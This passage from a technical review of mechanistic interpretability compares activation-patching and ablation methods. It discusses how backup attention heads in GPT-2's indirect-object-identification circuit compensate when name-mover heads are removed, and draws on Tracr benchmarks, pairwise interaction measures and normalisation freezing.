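In larger models, the correlation falls as low as 0.15 (IOI with three new names in GPT-2 medium) and 0.10 (the greater-than task in GPT-2 XL).

The two IOI rows are the best evidence because they use the same model and task and differ only in the corrupted prompt. The gender bias result fits less well. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the bound to argue that an earlier gender bias study found almost equal effects in both directions because its prompts differed by a single pronoun. Yet their own gender bias task has a much lower correlation than subject-verb agreement, where the prompts also differ by one word; even a small change in wording can change activations a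 lot.

A rank correlation is also an imperfect measure of interaction because it gives every head equal weight. Most heads have effects near zero, so their order may be largely noise. GPT-2 medium has 384 heads, which may partly explain its low correlation.

Close prompts are not always the better choice. With swapped names, a noising ranking leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, including L5H5, which ranks second with three new names. An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests why. They replaced the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads with outputs from altered sentences, which changed either the position of the repeated name, its identity, or both. The logit differences were:

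| Identity of the repeated name | Original position | Inverted position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Exchanged with the other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The heads carry both kinds of information, but position matters more, and the position information comes from the induction and duplicate token heads. If a corrupted prompt swaps the two names throughout, the repeated name still appears in the same positions, so the induction heads produce nearly the same signal on both prompts and patching them changes little.

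Patching these four heads reduces the logit difference by between 1.10 and 6.71, depending on the source of the replacement. The effects of changing the position and name information are nearly additive. Inverting the position reduces the logit difference by 4.54, exchanging the names reduces it by 1.78, and doing both reduces it by 6.71, which is 0.39 more than the sum of the separate effects.

### Compiled test programs

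Some benchmarks for circuit discovery use transformers that a compiler, Tracr, built from short programs, so their circuits are known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured J in all 129 Tracr programs in one benchmark's repository. In 99 of them, |J| was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs.

The compiler's design explains this. Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching a component can produce an interaction only if a later operation combines that component's output with something else that the corruption changes, for example by comparing two counts. Otherwise the two changes add. Even in the other 30 programs, J was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

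A method that scores components one at a time can therefore do well on these programs and still miss backup heads in a trained model. A benchmark for joint patching would need programs deliberately built with components that can substitute for each other. J alone would not be enough to choose these programs, since it is zero for every component in the earlier two-out-of-three example.

### Zero, mean and other-prompt ablation

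Zero ablation removes everything a head contributes, while noising removes only the information that differs between two prompts. Mean ablation removes whatever varies across the averaged prompts, so its effect depends on which prompts are chosen. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names because an average over IOI sentences would still encode that a name repeats. They averaged within each template to preserve grammatical information.

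Mean ablation usually leaves the denoising effect and J undefined, because no prompt produces the average activation and so no corrupted run contains it. Interactions between pairs can still be measured. For the first four MLPs in the greater-than task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues repeated the pairwise test with values from matched prompts instead of averages. All six interactions kept their signs. Most changed little, but the one between MLPs 2 and 3 fell from 0.134 to 0.087, and the one between MLPs 1 and 3 went from −0.039 to −0.057.

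Gong and colleagues compared four replacement rules by how well each recovered the documented backup heads, measured by AUC:

| Replacement | Single ablation | Conditional co-ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Average | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Activation from a random prompt and position | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Random values with matching mean and spread | 0.699 | 0.963 |

Comparing two model states has an advantage under every replacement rule, although the gap shrinks from 0.34 with zero ablation to 0.22 with mean ablation. Zero ablation, the paper's default, gives the lowest score in both columns. The third rule differs from noising because its replacement can come from any position in any IOI prompt, whereas noising uses the same position in a matched prompt. Papers call both methods "resample" ablation, so two experiments described by that name may not have removed the same information.

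### Activations that no prompt produces

A patched run combines activations from different prompts, and the combination may never occur in normal use. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a small constructed network in which this gives a misleading result. The network answers "A" if any of three neurons is active. Natural class A inputs activate only the first or second neuron, and natural class B inputs activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B activation changes the answer to "A", which seems to confirm that this difference encodes the class. For one of the two class B inputs, however, the change comes entirely from the third neuron, which no natural input activates.

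In their example, each of the two class A activations produces the answer "A", but the average of the two activates none of the three neurons. Replacing an activation with an average can therefore remove information that all the averaged examples share.

When an experimenter patches whole heads, each head's output may come from a real prompt, but the combination does not. This affects interactions in particular, because the formula compares mixed states with unmixed ones. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the logit difference, and a later neuron adds 1 whenever one head is clean and the other corrupted, which never happens on a natural prompt:

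| | Both clean | A corrupted | B corrupted | Both corrupted | Interaction under noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the neuron | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| With the neuron | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | +2 |

With the neuron included, the heads look like partial backups for each other, although their effects are additive on every natural prompt. Denoising uses the same four states, so it would not reveal the error. Checking whether later neurons' activations leave their usual range in the mixed runs could reveal it.

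Grant and colleagues found that three common methods move activations away from their natural distribution, but none is the whole-head patching used in pairwise studies. They stress that such shifts are often harmless, for instance when the change is in a direction that doesn't affect later layers. Because a shift can be harmless in only some contexts, they recommend repeating a patch in several contexts and reporting how far it moves the activations.

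Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested the danger in pretrained language models by planting pathways that are silent on every benchmark prompt. Having planted the pathways, Liu could tell which patches depended on them. Distributed alignment search is a method that learns which direction in an activation to replace. On a gender task, between 81% and 100% of its successes worked mainly through planted pathways when those pathways were present during training. Liu's test identified such cases with an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00, provided that the pathway showed up as unusual activity in individual neurons.

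These percentages come from planted pathways and from patches optimised to succeed, so they don't estimate how often a fixed patch of two heads goes wrong. A search over sets of heads falls between an optimised patch and a fixed one, because it leaves the replacement values unchanged but selects the combinations with the largest effects. Some of those effects could come from unnatural states.

The evidence is mostly against the backup heads' response being an artefact of ablation, a possibility that arises because no ordinary IOI prompt removes the name movers. Gong and colleagues found that, in the intact model, the documented backups attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence 5.8 times as strongly as other heads do (average weights of 0.19 and 0.03). Rushing and Nanda found that backups sometimes copy names in ordinary text. Together, these findings suggest that ablation strengthens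 a pathway the model already uses.

### Freezing the normalisation

Normalisation is one source of curvature that experimenters can remove. Gong and colleagues did so by holding the normalisation factors at their clean values. As a check, they replayed these values in an otherwise intact run and reproduced the original logits to within 0.001.

Freezing the rescaling factors raised the AUC for recovering the documented backups from 0.941 to 0.983. Freezing both these factors and the average that each step subtracts gave 0.978. The backups' scores fell slightly, from 0.076 to 0.062, but the average score of the other heads fell from about zero to −0.030, so the two groups became easier to separate. Some of the other heads probably work through the name movers and lose influence without them, and rescaling had partly hidden this loss.

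The frozen model is also artificial, because it divides an ablated stream by normalisation factors from an intact one, so the higher AUC doesn't make the frozen score the true one. Leaving the normalisation free is better for studying how the model behaves after an ablation, while freezing it can help researchers find heads that respond specifically to the name movers.

### Different circuits from different inputs

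Changing the prompts can change which circuit a search finds, even when the mechanism stays the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, five Pythia models had to copy a token that had followed the same five tokens earlier in the prompt. The experimenters varied only how common the tokens were in the training data and extracted 75 circuits with ACDC.

Circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but connections specific to one frequency band also helped on the others. In the four larger models, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Sampling new tokens from the same band also changed the circuit, which suggests that the search chose arbitrarily among interchangeable connections. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the experimenters trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending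 on a cue. The tests found the difference in the six models where direct ablations had shown separate components for the two rules.

Changes to the structure of the prompt may matter more. Franco and others found that the IOI circuits of individual prompts fell into families according to their template. For conditional co-ablation, however, the template made little difference. Gong and colleagues obtained AUCs of 0.94 on the original template and 0.93 and 0.92 on two others.

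The evaluation method can affect the result more than the inputs do. One common test keeps every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, while a stricter one keeps only the connections the search selected. The first test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Patching a whole head also changes all of its outgoing connections, so the interactions measured between heads may differ from those between the individual connections in a circuit diagram.

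### Do the backup heads respond?

Two results from earlier sections seem to conflict. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the name movers hardly changed the effects of L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, three of the four backups that most resemble name movers. Gong and colleagues found that the direct contribution of the documented backups tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. The experiments differ in four ways:

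| | Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Gong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Each backup separately | All eight together |
| Replacement | Output on a matched three-name prompt | Zero |
| Measure | Total effect of ablating the head | Direct contribution to the logit difference |
| Prompts | 1,000 pairs from the original IOI generator | 96 per sample, one template |

The choice of heads explains most of the conflict, since a group's total contribution can triple even when three of its members barely respond. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' figures for all eight backup heads sum to 0.45 in the intact model and 1.51 with the name movers ablated, which is also roughly a tripling. L11H2 and L10H2 account for 81% of the growth, and the three unresponsive heads for about 1%. The close match with Gong and colleagues' figures is partly luck, because these are total rather than direct effects, and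 summing separate effects does not give their joint effect.

The choice of measure could still matter for L10H10 and L10H1, though not for L9H0, which comes too early in the model to respond. If a negative head cancels the extra copying by L10H10 and L10H1, as suggested earlier, their direct contributions will grow while their total effects stay flat. Gong and colleagues give separate figures for only one backup, L10H6, and for that head the measures agree fairly well. Its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21, and its total effect in the other study rose from 0.18 to 0.27.

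The replacement value could be a third explanation. On a three-name prompt, the name movers probably still copy some name. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the backups respond to a signal that copying has already happened. If so, the replacement may preserve that signal and keep the backups inactive, whereas zero ablation removes it. However, Wang and colleagues also used three-name prompts, though they averaged over them, and still saw the backups take over. The difference in prompts seems less likely to be decisive, although Gong and colleagues' template always puts the right answer before the other name, which could affect heads that attend to a particular mention.

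One experiment could separate these explanations. The researcher would remove the three name movers using zero ablation, mean ablation and matched replacement on the same prompts, and record each backup's direct contribution and total effect before and after each removal. This takes 52 runs per prompt, plus the runs that supply the replacement values. If L10H10's direct contribution grows under all three rules while its total effect stays flat, later components are cancelling the growth, and freezing the negative head L11H10 at its output from before the extra copying should reveal the cancellation. If the direct contribution grows only under zero ablation, the replacement value is causing the growth. If the direct contribution stays flat under every rule, L10H10 is just a weak name mover, and the compensation comes from other heads.
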